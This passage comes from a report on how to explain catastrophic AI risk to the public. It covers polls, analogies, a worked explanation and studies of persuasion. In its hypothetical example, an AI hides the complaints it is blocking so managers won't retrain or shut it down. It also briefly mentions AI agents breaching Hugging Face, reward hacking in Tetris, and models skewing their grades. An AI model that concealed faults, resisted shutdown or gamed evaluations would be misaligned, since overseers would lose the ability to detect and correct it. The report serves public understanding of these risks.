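| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good, or people are too gloomy about it |
| Not capable | 5% | AI isn't conscious, intelligent or independent enough |
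| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

The most common reason, "other priorities", is about salience, meaning how important an issue is to someone compared with other issues. A person can understand all four mechanisms and still think that governments should deal with climate change first. The statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which encouraged this reply, but respondents may still have been expressing a real preference. In YouGov's poll *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American adults could name up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In Rethink Priorities' survey, younger people gave the "other priorities" reason much more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%), perhaps because the other priority was so often climate change.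 The researchers found this difference while exploring the data, so it should be checked in a new sample.

People who answer "not yet" are saying partly that AI isn't capable enough to be dangerous and partly that preparation can wait. One respondent couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Another recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, which hadn't happened 39 years later. Rethink Priorities noticed that many of these people went straight from "it can't do this now" to "we needn't worry about it now". That would follow if dangerous AI were certain to arrive slowly, or if people could work out the precautions quickly once it arrived. An explainer can ask the listener which of these they have in mind. These people were also judging the chatbots of 2023, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so their view of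 what AI can do now is out of date.

Only the beliefs about control, capability and physical form contradict the mechanisms directly. Together, they account for at most 14.4% of those who disagreed, or about one in seven. The true share may be higher, because the coders counted only the reasons people wrote down. Somebody who wrote that AI won't cause extinction may have thought so because people can always switch it off, without saying so. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons, and may go on disagreeing for a different reason once someone has answered the first. The survey therefore doesn't show how many sceptics could be won over by explaining how AI works. The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the researchers did not weight it to match the country's population.

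Few people mentioned science fiction, so an explainer probably doesn't need to begin with killer robots.

### Whether people fear misuse or AI acting by itself

Americans are more worried about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% of adults were more concerned about human beings using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. Warnings about rogue agents had been in the news shortly before, so one might have expected the opposite result.

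The 33% is easy to misread, because the Quinnipiac University Poll made people choose between fear of AI acting by itself and fear of its misuse. Someone who feared both, but feared terrorists slightly more, would count only under misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September 2026, asked about each worry separately. Most people were worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more were worried that people would use it to harm others. Misuse ranked higher in both polls, but the second shows that a majority, rather than a third, fear AI acting by itself.

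People may think of misuse first because it requires no new ideas about machines. Someone who thinks AI is a database, or a tool that does exactly what its programmers wrote, can follow the misuse argument at once, because they only have to imagine a person using it to cause harm.

The polls don't show what people picture when they think of misuse. They may picture an engineered virus, but they could equally be thinking of telephone fraud, fake videos or a government spying on its citizens. One person who rejected the extinction statement thought that governments using AI on their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue AI. According to CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms*, a large portion of Americans also believe that other countries could use AI models to harm people. An explainer who uses "misuse" to mean biological weapons should therefore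 say so, because the listener may be thinking of a different danger.

People also seem to take the idea of losing their ability to decide for themselves more seriously than specialists do. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, compared with 65% who saw a high risk to jobs and 33% who saw a high risk of extinction. The idea resembles the gradual surrender of power, a mechanism that Bengio and colleagues treat as highly speculative. Respondents may have had something smaller in mind, such as relying on a chatbot to write emails, but an explainer can still start from this familiar concern. The largest share, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which could be either misuse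 or loss of control, depending on whether anyone told the AI to do it.

### How well people think they understand

People often don't notice the gaps in their own mental models. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). Participants rated how well they understood everyday things such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that only someone who knew how the thing worked could answer, such as how to pick the lock.

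Participants were much less overconfident about facts, such as the capitals of countries, or about the plots of films. People generally know whether they can name a capital. But they have seen a zip work thousands of times and can name its parts, and they mistake this for knowing how it works. They rarely have to explain a zip to anyone, so they don't discover the mistake.

The same thing could easily happen with AI, which many people use every week and few ever have to explain. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, polled 2,000 Americans that autumn. Most said they had a basic understanding or a working knowledge of AI, and few claimed advanced knowledge. Comparing this with the 72% who were wrong about what a chatbot does with a question suggests overconfidence, but the evidence isn't firm, because different people answered the two polls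 and someone who has learned to use a chatbot might fairly claim a "basic" understanding. Rozenblit and Keil also found that the illusion was strongest for devices whose working parts people can mostly see. An AI system has no visible parts, so people may be readier to admit that they don't understand it.

Their procedure is still useful to an explainer. Before discussing the off switch, she can ask the listener how switching off a misbehaving AI system would work in practice. Who would notice the problem? How would they know it was serious enough to stop everything, and what would they lose by stopping? A listener who thought the off switch was a complete answer may find that they can't explain parts of it. If they explain it well, the explainer learns what their objection is. Unlike a multiple-choice test, these questions reveal very little of the argument. She should ask in a friendly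 way, though, because an adult who has just failed to explain something in front of other people may not want to learn about it.

### What technical training adds

Gaps like these don't come simply from a lack of technical education, because many people who work on AI have them too. A third of Field's 111 experts thought that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, as did some of the lay people who rejected the extinction statement. The "not yet" objection was also common, with 42% of the experts agreeing that AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field collected these answers before the incidents of 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

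Field's summary misreports the best-known number from the survey. It gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and 63% knew the name at most. So more than 21% had heard of it, though most couldn't have explained it. The experts were often unfamiliar with terms from their own subject too. For example, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, or knew only the name, although it is a standard idea in the theory of how systems learn from examples. Experts in a large field know their own specialty, and most of them have never worked in AI safety.

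Field found that the experts' opinions formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that it would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off and that others overstate the risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives such as self-preservation and knew more AI safety terms. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

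The numbers are too small to prove that knowledge reduces confidence in the off switch. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, and 15% of 25 is about four people. About ten of the 111 participants were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through the fellowship he belonged to. They would know the terms, and they rejected the off switch far more firmly than anyone else, so the difference between 15% and 41% may largely be a difference between professions. Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their opinions. That is also weak evidence, because only 87 people got that far.

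Still, the survey gives good reason to doubt that technical training is enough to understand catastrophic risk. A course in machine learning teaches people how to train a system and measure its mistakes. It needn't include the argument that an agent with a goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, so an engineer could spend a whole career without hearing it. That argument is about means and ends, not mathematics, and Denise could follow it in the few minutes between haircuts.

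Training seems to help people criticise the details. One of Field's respondents complained that a passage just extended a line on a graph, and said the same reasoning would have transistors eventually shrink below the smallest length physics allows. Someone explaining the risk to engineers can therefore skip the points about the database and the faulty line of code, but should expect hard questions about the evidence. They will still need to explain from the beginning why the off switch might not be enough.

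## Building an explanation in plain language

It is better to explain one mechanism of catastrophic AI risk properly than to mention several. People who explain the risk usually know several arguments for it and want to include them all, but a listener who hears about engineered viruses, off switches, corporate rivalry and the slow loss of human skills within five minutes will probably remember little more than that AI is dangerous.

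### Choosing the argument

AI Impacts' ten arguments are a good set to choose from, because each one comes in short steps with objections. AI Impacts doesn't say which arguments a newcomer would find easiest, so the table orders them by a rough judgement of how much a person would have to learn about AI first.

| Argument | In plain words | What a newcomer must learn about AI | An objection on the list |
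|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Many people who study the question put the chance of extinction or something similar at around 0.4% to 5% | Nothing | None of these groups has shown that it can forecast such speculative events more than five years ahead |
| Large impacts | AI will change the world a great deal, and big changes bring big risks | Nothing | Electricity has large impacts too, and nobody calls power companies an existential risk |
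| Human non-alignment | AI could give a few people the power to create a world that most others would hate | Nothing | The same is true of anything that gives people power |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Rivals push each other into risks that none of them wants | Nothing | AI might not make rivalries worse |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will help people invent terrible weapons and let more people get them | It can help with science | People may never use a weapon that exists |
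| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand over decisions to better decision-makers until they control nothing | It can do more than chat | Owning excellent software doesn't usually make people powerless |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | It may speed up research | AI may also help people decide faster |
| Second species | People dominate other animals by being cleverer, so something cleverer would dominate people | It may outdo people at most things | Elephants are much cleverer than beetles and don't seem to dominate them |
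| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work, so a powerful one could do great damage unexpectedly | How training works, and why nobody can check the result by looking inside | People have long used and improved living things without understanding them |
| Competent non-aligned agents | People build very capable systems with the wrong goals and lose control to them | All of the above about training, plus what an agent is and why it might resist being switched off | Their goals might not be bad for people |

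Only the last two arguments require much knowledge of how developers make AI. Unfortunately, they are also the only two that cover how a system could end up doing something its makers never intended. The second species argument is easier because it goes from "cleverer" to "dominant" without covering this. Expert opinion is easier still, but someone who knows only that experts are worried would get no marks on question 1 of the sample test.

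For a listener who has a few minutes and no interest in computers, the argument about catastrophic tools or the one about multi-agent dynamics is probably the best choice. Both describe people behaving in familiar ways, and Denise found her own example of rivalry in the hair trade. The loss of control argument takes longer to explain. How easy an argument is to explain also has little to do with how convincing people find it, which researchers have measured separately.

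AI Impacts warns that its arguments often describe the same path to the same catastrophe using different concepts. The last three overlap in this way, so a listener who hears them in a row may mistake them for three independent reasons to worry.

### Deciding what to leave out

The next job is to write down the steps, such as the five for loss of control near the start of this report, and simplify them. A lay explanation should be a coarser model than an expert's, with fewer parts that still fit together. Just shortening each sentence often fails, because the reader still needs to have all the ideas an expert has. Passengers can find their way across a city with an underground railway map that leaves out nearly every street, but they couldn't read a street map shrunk to the same size.

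In the second step of its argument about black boxes, AI Impacts writes that developers create AI by "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors". A newcomer knows all of those words, but the sentence is only clear to someone who already understands the idea. A less detailed version would be that developers adjust a system again and again until it does what they want, without telling it how, so they often can't explain how it does it. This leaves out the randomness, which the listener doesn't need to know about.

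It helps to write down beforehand what a listener should be able to tell a friend afterwards. For loss of control, that is the four points that earn marks on question 1. The explainer can leave out anything that doesn't help the listener make those points, including the number of connections in a network, company names, the expected date of superhuman AI and consciousness (unless the listener raises it).

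Some true details mislead readers. Suppose a writer wants a poster to explain that one general AI system could do many different jobs. The writer contrasts an ordinary chess AI, which learns by playing chess, with a general AI, which would write its own chess program. A general AI might well do that, but readers will think that "general AI" means a machine for making other AIs.

Then the explainer can replace the technical terms:

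- "Misalignment" can become "it learned to aim for the wrong thing".
- "Instrumental convergence" can become "whatever it is trying to do, it can't do it while it is switched off".
- "Agent" can become "an AI that works through a long job by itself".
- "Capabilities" can become "what it can do".

Ordinary words with a technical meaning are harder to spot. In everyday speech, a reward is something the recipient enjoys, but in training it is a score that an algorithm uses to make similar behaviour more likely. A listener who pictures an AI system enjoying a treat has the effect roughly right, but may then imagine the system feeling greedy or resentful. "Control" can also confuse people. A specialist may write that an orangutan uses a stick to control juice while people control the orangutan, but few people use the word that way in everyday conversation.

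### What comparisons convey

A comparison lets people use knowledge they already have, but they also apply the parts of it that aren't true of AI.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is full of comparisons, which drew mixed reviews. Transformer's *Book Review* found that the parables that open each chapter often got the point across. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thought the book more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing, but full of examples that don't quite make sense. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that parables and analogies took the place of evidence. They have a stake in the matter, since they write that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, but their complaint is fair as a warning, because a comparison can help someone understand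 a claim without giving them any reason to believe it.

The book's second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted". Saying that developers grow AI more than they build it quickly corrects the belief that a programmer wrote every line of its behaviour. *Resources for Chapter 2*, the book's online supplement, uses the comparison to explain why AI breaks assumptions that people usually make about human inventions. But living things grow, and they also try to stay alive, so someone who hears only this comparison may conclude that AI resists shutdown from a survival instinct, which is answer A to question 2 in a different form. They might also think of wheat, which farmers improved for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and not see why growing AI is a problem. It is safer to say first that developers train the system and nobody writes its behaviour, and to add "grown" only as a reminder.

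The comparison with a more capable species shows that one species can harm another without hating it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas are stronger than people but their survival depends on what people decide. Listeners who take the comparison literally may expect AI to compete for territory or to have evolved a wish to dominate. They may also reasonably ask, as Transformer's reviewer did about the book, why people keep monkeys around at all. AI Impacts points out that powerful countries have ruled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. So the comparison conveys that people could lose power, but leaves open whether they would die.

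Comparing AI with nuclear weapons conveys the scale of the harm and reminds people that governments have controlled dangerous technology before, but it doesn't explain how AI would cause the harm. A bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so the comparison suits misuse but is misleading for loss of control, where AI causes harm without anyone deciding that it should. Some listeners will also assume that AI needs rare materials that inspectors can count, when anyone can copy a freely available AI system.

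Most people know a story about a genie who grants a wish literally, with terrible results. It shows clearly that a system can do what someone asked for and still not do what they wanted. But it also encourages the false belief that AI is too stupid to understand what people mean, and that careful wording would solve the problem. Today's chatbots understand most requests quite well. In the loss-of-control argument, the fault arises earlier, in training, and a system could understand exactly what its makers wanted while pursuing something else. Giving the genie habits learned from a previous owner would make the story more accurate, but the analogy would then hardly be worth using.

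The book also compares AI training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet food because it contained energy. Humans then invented sucralose, which is sweet but has almost none. The comparison is meant to show that training for one thing can produce a taste for another. The reviewer in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* drew nearly the opposite lesson, that because industrial societies have too much food, sucralose steers people back towards being healthy, which is closer to what evolution selected for. The reviewer knew this wasn't the intended point, but wrote that "the trouble with analogies is that they don't tell me where to stop".

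Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the arrival of superhuman AI to an ice cube in hot water, according to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*. Nobody can predict each molecule's path, but the ice will certainly melt. The comparison explains how someone can be confident about an outcome without knowing when it will happen. It also makes a claim that many researchers reject seem as certain as physics.

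An explainer can avoid much of the confusion a comparison causes by saying where it stops: "Like a cleverer species, AI might be something we can't stop. But it isn't alive and it doesn't hate us." She can also first ask what AI reminds the listener of, since someone who says "a very fast librarian" needs a different explanation from someone who says "a teenager with my credit card." In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the public's metaphors for AI because these can reveal assumptions that people find hard to put into words.

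### Experiments on wording

No experiment seems to have tested these comparisons against each other. Recent studies have tested how much it matters whether a text describes AI as if it were a person.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems. Half the texts used human-like wording, such as "how they think", and the other half replaced it with phrases like "the mechanisms behind them". With results for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference for 12 of the 13 opinions measured, including whether people might lose control of AI. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, a 2025 experiment with 122 students, is a little less reassuring. On average, students blamed an AI equally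 for bad medical advice whether or not it was the subject of the sentences, but those with little experience of AI seemed to blame it more when it was. That result is weak and needs repeating in a larger sample.

So an explainer probably doesn't have to rewrite every sentence in which an AI "learns" or "tries" something. But these experiments measured opinions, and wording might still affect whether people can explain a mechanism correctly.

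Hou and colleagues also had 97 people read articles about severe risks from AI, one of which likened its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong; for safety testing, the data were about 37 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. The results on loss of control were inconclusive. A frightening text may therefore make people gloomier about AI in general without clearly changing their view of the danger it describes. This study had no comparison group, so some of the change could be a demand effect, in which people give the answers they think the researchers want.

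Explanations can also increase people's confidence without improving their understanding. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 470 Americans were randomly assigned to watch one of three short videos about chatbots, or none. The "machine" video explained word prediction, the "tool" video listed uses, and the "companion" video presented chatbots as social partners. Only the companion video changed how far people credited chatbots with mental capacities such as having intentions (2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 for everyone else). But people who watched any of the videos were more confident in their answers, averaging 4.95 compared with 4.47 for those who watched nothing. Listeners who say that an explanation makes sense may therefore be reporting their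 confidence rather than their understanding.

The argument for loss of control doesn't depend on consciousness, though many explainers will be tempted to say that AI isn't conscious. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends saying so, after defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data. In interviews and focus groups, people who had said that AI might take over seemed reassured. FrameWorks, which wanted to turn attention from "dystopian concerns" to bias and injustice, counts this as a success. As an aid to understanding, it was only half a success, because people dropped a bad reason for expecting a takeover but some apparently concluded that a takeover was impossible, which doesn't follow. If the listener brings up consciousness, the comparison with a satnav is a better answer.

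FrameWorks' evidence is also dated. According to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the survey experiments, with 7,867 people, ran from July 2022 to March 2023, when most people had never used an AI agent. They show that simple comparisons can work when they match the point being explained. Describing AI as an amplifier, which makes the biases in its data louder, helped people see that its results aren't automatically objective. But the metaphors FrameWorks tested were about bias, so the experiments don't show whether they would help explain catastrophic risk.

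### The disputed step and the best objection

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputed different parts of its argument. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, objected that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* asked why nobody would notice a seriously misaligned system before it could cause extinction, and why AI should develop bizarre preferences when nearly all living things have normal ones.

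A short explanation can't cover every doubt, so the explainer should choose the step that informed people dispute most and say that it is disputed when she reaches it. For loss of control, that step is the claim that people couldn't stop the system. A general disclaimer at the end, such as "not everyone agrees", doesn't tell the audience what the disagreement is about.

An explanation should answer an objection that would defeat the argument if it were true, stated in a way that the people who hold it would recognise. "Robots can't even climb stairs" is easy to answer, but listeners who hear only that objection answered will feel cheated when they later meet a serious sceptic. The reviewer's question about noticing the problem early is much better, because it gives a reason to expect a good outcome even if training goes wrong.

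Explanations also need a date, because the state of a dispute can change. When Changing Lanes republished its review, the reviewer added that an Anthropic report suggested AI might be starting to want things after all. Anthropic had asked its models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. This behavior falls short of a wish to survive, but it is directly relevant to the reviewer's earlier doubt that AI would want things.

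### Evidence from climate science

The best evidence that a short explanation of a mechanism can teach people comes from research on global warming. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark (2016) first asked 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego how global warming works. Although 80% accepted that the world was warming, only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, and nobody correctly explained the central mechanism. The Earth takes in visible light and gives off infrared light, and greenhouse gases absorb some of the infrared on its way out. When people add more of these gases, energy leaves more slowly and the planet warms.

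Ranney and Clark put this into a 400-word text, which takes about two minutes to read, and tested people before and after. Among 80 Berkeley students, knowledge rose from 3.8 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 9, and was still 6.3 about four days later. A more varied online group of 38 people went from 1.9 to 4.8, then fell back to 3.9. In a third experiment, 63 high-school pupils had three 15-minute lessons and retained some of what they had learned more than a month later. Pupils who also learned six striking climate statistics remembered roughly twice as much of the mechanism as those given statistics on other subjects.

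Acceptance of global warming rose much less than knowledge did. Among the Berkeley students, it went from 6.20 to 6.54 on a scale from 1 to 9, a rise of about 4% of the scale, compared with 30% for knowledge. At the later test it was 6.44. Acceptance is also a poor sign of understanding. In another experiment, seven statistics that didn't explain the mechanism raised it about as much as the 400 words had, and in the last experiment, misleading statistics lowered it.

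Other researchers have doubted how far this approach can go. According to Skeptical Science, the social scientist Dan Kahan argues that political and cultural identity can be strong enough to stop people from accepting facts. Ranney and Clark found no sign that conservatives responded worse, but their online group had only 38 people, so they could easily have missed a difference. Taube et al. (2023) raised the possibility that explaining the mechanism works better for environmentalists than for everybody else. In *Addressing Global Warming Denialism*, Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020) re-examined mechanism-based explanations, starting from the observation that public opinion and behaviour had barely improved despite the scientific consensus. Ranney and Clark had been more optimistic, citing a rise in American acceptance of global warming to 81%.

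The climate experiments' finding about knowledge is more useful for AI than their finding about acceptance. Ranney and Clark think the climate mechanism persuades people partly because those who deny global warming have no mechanism of their own. Sceptics about AI catastrophe, however, can name a step in the argument and say why they expect it to fail, so someone who learns the argument may reasonably become less convinced. Physicists have also measured each step of the greenhouse effect, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so there are no figures from past cases to reinforce the lesson. It seems reasonable to hope that a few hundred words can teach the loss-of-control argument, but the climate experiments give no reason to expect that the same words will make people believe it.

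### A worked example

The left column below is a 200-word explanation of loss of control. The right column explains each sentence using the scoring key from the sample test.

| Explanation | Why the sentence is there |
|---|---|
| Programmers don't write an AI system's behaviour line by line; they train it, by rewarding results they like. | It replaces the idea of a faulty line of code before the listener can rely on it. |
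| Suppose a company rewards an AI whenever customer complaints fall. | A familiar case needs no technical terms. It isn't the port from question 4, because then the test would only measure memory. |
| The AI might learn to treat customers well, or it might learn to stop their complaints getting through. | First mark: training can produce an aim nobody intended. Training can also go right, so the sentence says "might". |
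| In tests, the two can look the same. | Second mark: the makers may not notice. |
| Now the company lets the AI work for months by itself, with access to email, money and other computers. | This describes an agent without using the word. |
| If managers noticed that it was blocking complaints, they would retrain it or switch it off, and complaints would get through again. | Newcomers find the next step the strangest, so this one prepares it carefully. |
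| So hiding the problem helps it keep complaints down, and it needs no fear or hatred to do that. | Third mark. The second half is for Martin. |
| Some researchers think that a far more capable AI, in charge of things people depend on, could hide a wrong aim until nobody was able to stop it. | Fourth mark. "Some researchers think" shows where the argument moves from an ordinary office problem to a prediction. |
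| It would then carry on, even if millions died or humanity lost control of its future for good. | The harm appears once, after the listener has heard how it would come about. |
| Other researchers doubt that people would be unable to stop it. | This marks the disputed step. |
| Weaker systems would misbehave first, they say, while people could still switch them off and learn from the mistake. | This is the best objection, in terms its supporters would accept. |
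| That is enough only if people spot the early signs. | The listener learns what the disagreement depends on and can make up their own mind. |

The explanation leaves a lot out, including evidence and the reason a company would give an AI so much access, which would need the argument about competition. A listener who asks about either has understood enough for a longer conversation.

Now compare a faulty version:

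> AI grows rather than being built, and it is growing into a new species far more intelligent than we are. We can't predict what a superintelligence with a misaligned utility function will want. Once it crosses the threshold, it will see that humans are in its way and treat us as we treat ants. You can't switch off something smarter than you. Hundreds of scientists say this is as dangerous as nuclear war.

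This is livelier than the first version, and plenty of people would remember it better. The trouble shows when they take the test. (The answers here are invented, apart from one.)

On question 2, Denise chooses A, that the system is afraid to die, because she has just heard that it is growing. Martin chooses D, that it sees people as enemies, because of the ants. Both have understood the text.

On question 1, a third listener writes, "It gets to a certain level of intelligence and then it takes over." That earns nothing, or one mark from a generous marker, because the faulty version leaves out what training has to do with it and why the system would hide anything. Real readers leave the same gap. The reviewer at I'd Rather Be Writing explained well that researchers can't be sure how a "grown" AI will turn out, then wrote that once AI reaches superintelligence, "humans are no longer in control".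 That sentence skips the steps between the two points, though the review is a summary and its author may know more than it includes.

The faulty version does worst on question 4, about the port. Martin expects the agent to drop a container on the manager. Denise can't think what it would do, because she has heard about ants and nuclear war but not about what a system does to earn its rewards. Neither suggests keeping the log out of the agent's reach. A fourth listener quotes "misaligned utility function" in his answer, but when the marker asks what it means, he says it is a kind of software fault.

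In answer to question 5, several people write that the scientists might be exaggerating. That doubt is reasonable, and it's the only one the text gave them, but it isn't an objection to any step of the argument. The text also misreports the 2023 statement, which didn't say that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war.

Answers like these show which sentence to rewrite. If several listeners choose A, the explainer should look for anything that makes the system sound alive. If they do well on question 1 and badly on question 4, they have probably memorised the example, and a second example from a different trade may help. If they can't name an objection, she should check whether she gave one they could understand. Half a dozen listeners are enough to find the worst faults, and finding them is much cheaper before recruiting the 712 people for a proper trial.

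## What short arguments and public talks change

Several researchers have tested explanations of AI risk on larger audiences, but they mostly asked for opinions, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how worried people feel. None of the three studies closest to the subject included a question with a right or wrong answer. The studies do show how much a few minutes' reading or an evening's talk changes people's opinions, although the measured change depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

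### One argument at a time

The survey in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* began casually, when the two people writing up the ten arguments in the table above wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to convince the public. The results confused them, so they ran more rounds, for a total of four in 2024 with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest.

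Each person first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. AI Impacts used ten real arguments and one decoy. It introduced the decoy as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the decoy's only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

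In the largest round, 65% of people gave the same probability before and after, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average, from a starting average of 24%. This small change might be due to chance. If the roughly 175 people who changed their answer had each chosen the direction by coin toss, a gap this wide between the number raising and lowering their estimates would appear about one time in 14.

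The arguments that raised estimates most were human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and speed, in which ordinary human activity gets out of control. Next came second species, competent non-aligned agents and inferiority, in which the danger comes from the AI systems. Black boxes, large impacts and multi-agent dynamics did about as badly as the music text, and expert opinion did worst. An argument that is easy to explain isn't always persuasive. Catastrophic tools and multi-agent dynamics both require almost no knowledge of AI, but the first was among the most persuasive arguments and the second was among the least. The ranking is uncertain because so few people read each argument. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each one, and perhaps nine of them raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so a handful of different answers would change the order.

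The appeal to expert opinion may have failed for a simple reason, which one of AI Impacts' readers pointed out. The text gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts put on human extinction, but the average respondent had started at 24%. Someone who understood the text and trusts experts should therefore lower their estimate, which would count as a failure in a survey that measures success by increases.

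Asking people how compelling they found an argument was even less informative. Every text averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the one about music ranked third. Respondents may have judged it as an argument about music, which it made quite well, or they may just have been polite. One person rated an argument 4 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts took the music result as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise.

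The way people entered their answers also mattered. They typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates from the start, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer seem respectable. Buttons also hide some changes and exaggerate others. One button covered 5% to 25%, and AI Impacts counted it as roughly 11%, the geometric mean (√(5 × 25)). A move from 6% to 24% would therefore not show up, while a move from 24% to 26% would look like a jump. Buttons should have registered fewer changes than typed numbers, but to AI Impacts' surprise people changed their answers about as often with either. That is hard to explain if people had settled estimates that the argument shifted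 slightly.

### Asking people whether they have changed

A pilot experiment by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, produced far more impressive results. Wilson had 100 Americans read one of four short texts, which took them three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, including 21% who were "much more concerned". 80% said they had become more supportive of federal rules for AI, and 32% much more supportive.

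The four texts took different approaches:

- One reported that many experts are worried.
- One explained that AI systems pursue goals literally, with the example of a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game for good. It then explained why such a system might resist being shut down.
- One asked readers to imagine being eight years old and owning a trillion-dollar company. The child has to hire an adult to run it, but a flatterer or a schemer could pass any test an eight-year-old could think up. Developers who judge an AI system by its behaviour in training are in a similar position.
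- One told a story in which companies keep training away the misbehaviour they can see, while AI systems learn to avoid getting caught and take over more and more decisions.

Wilson questioned people only once, after they had read the text, and asked how it had changed their minds. To answer accurately, they would have to remember how worried they had been before reading and compare that with how they felt now. Many probably answered an easier question, such as whether the text was worrying. The wording also suggests that the text should have had some effect, and paid readers can guess which one. Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives, and Wilson thanks them in the write-up for tolerating months of talk about AI risk.

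AI Impacts asked people before and after reading a similarly short text, and only 20% raised their estimate. Both results can be true, because a person can become more worried about a danger without thinking it more likely. But much of the gap between 20% and 79% probably comes from the way Wilson asked. An easy way to check would be to ask Wilson's questions to people who had just read about the history of the telephone. If a third of them also reported more concern about AI, the 79% would be much less impressive.

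Wilson also treats a Cohen's f of 0.228 for concern as evidence that the reading had a moderate effect. In this design, however, Cohen's f measures how much the averages for the four texts differ, not how much anyone's views changed. Those differences were small enough to be chance. If all four texts worked equally well, differences at least as large would appear 18% of the time for concern and 40% for regulation. The story did best and the text about literal goals did worst. This ranking deserves a larger experiment because the text about literal goals explained a mechanism most directly.

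Wilson has the impression from conversations that sceptics don't understand what the risks are, and would take them seriously if they did. The pilot can't test this, because it didn't check whether anyone understood the texts.

### An hour at Harvard

A public talk gives the argument more time. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed in March 2026, Soares first argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. For the next 35 minutes, Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised objections gathered beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that today's chatbots may be better able to interpret human goals than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

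The two people who wrote the study were on stage, and one of them was arguing for the conclusion that the study measured agreement with. The audience had chosen to come, and there was no control group.

Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The study's abstract instead gives the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. That change looks much bigger because of how the median was calculated. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could only stay at 50% or jump to another midpoint.

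People answering the question also had to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still be fairly relaxed about the future. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without that assumption, gave a median of 5%.

The table shows how many people changed their estimates, with AI Impacts' largest round for comparison.

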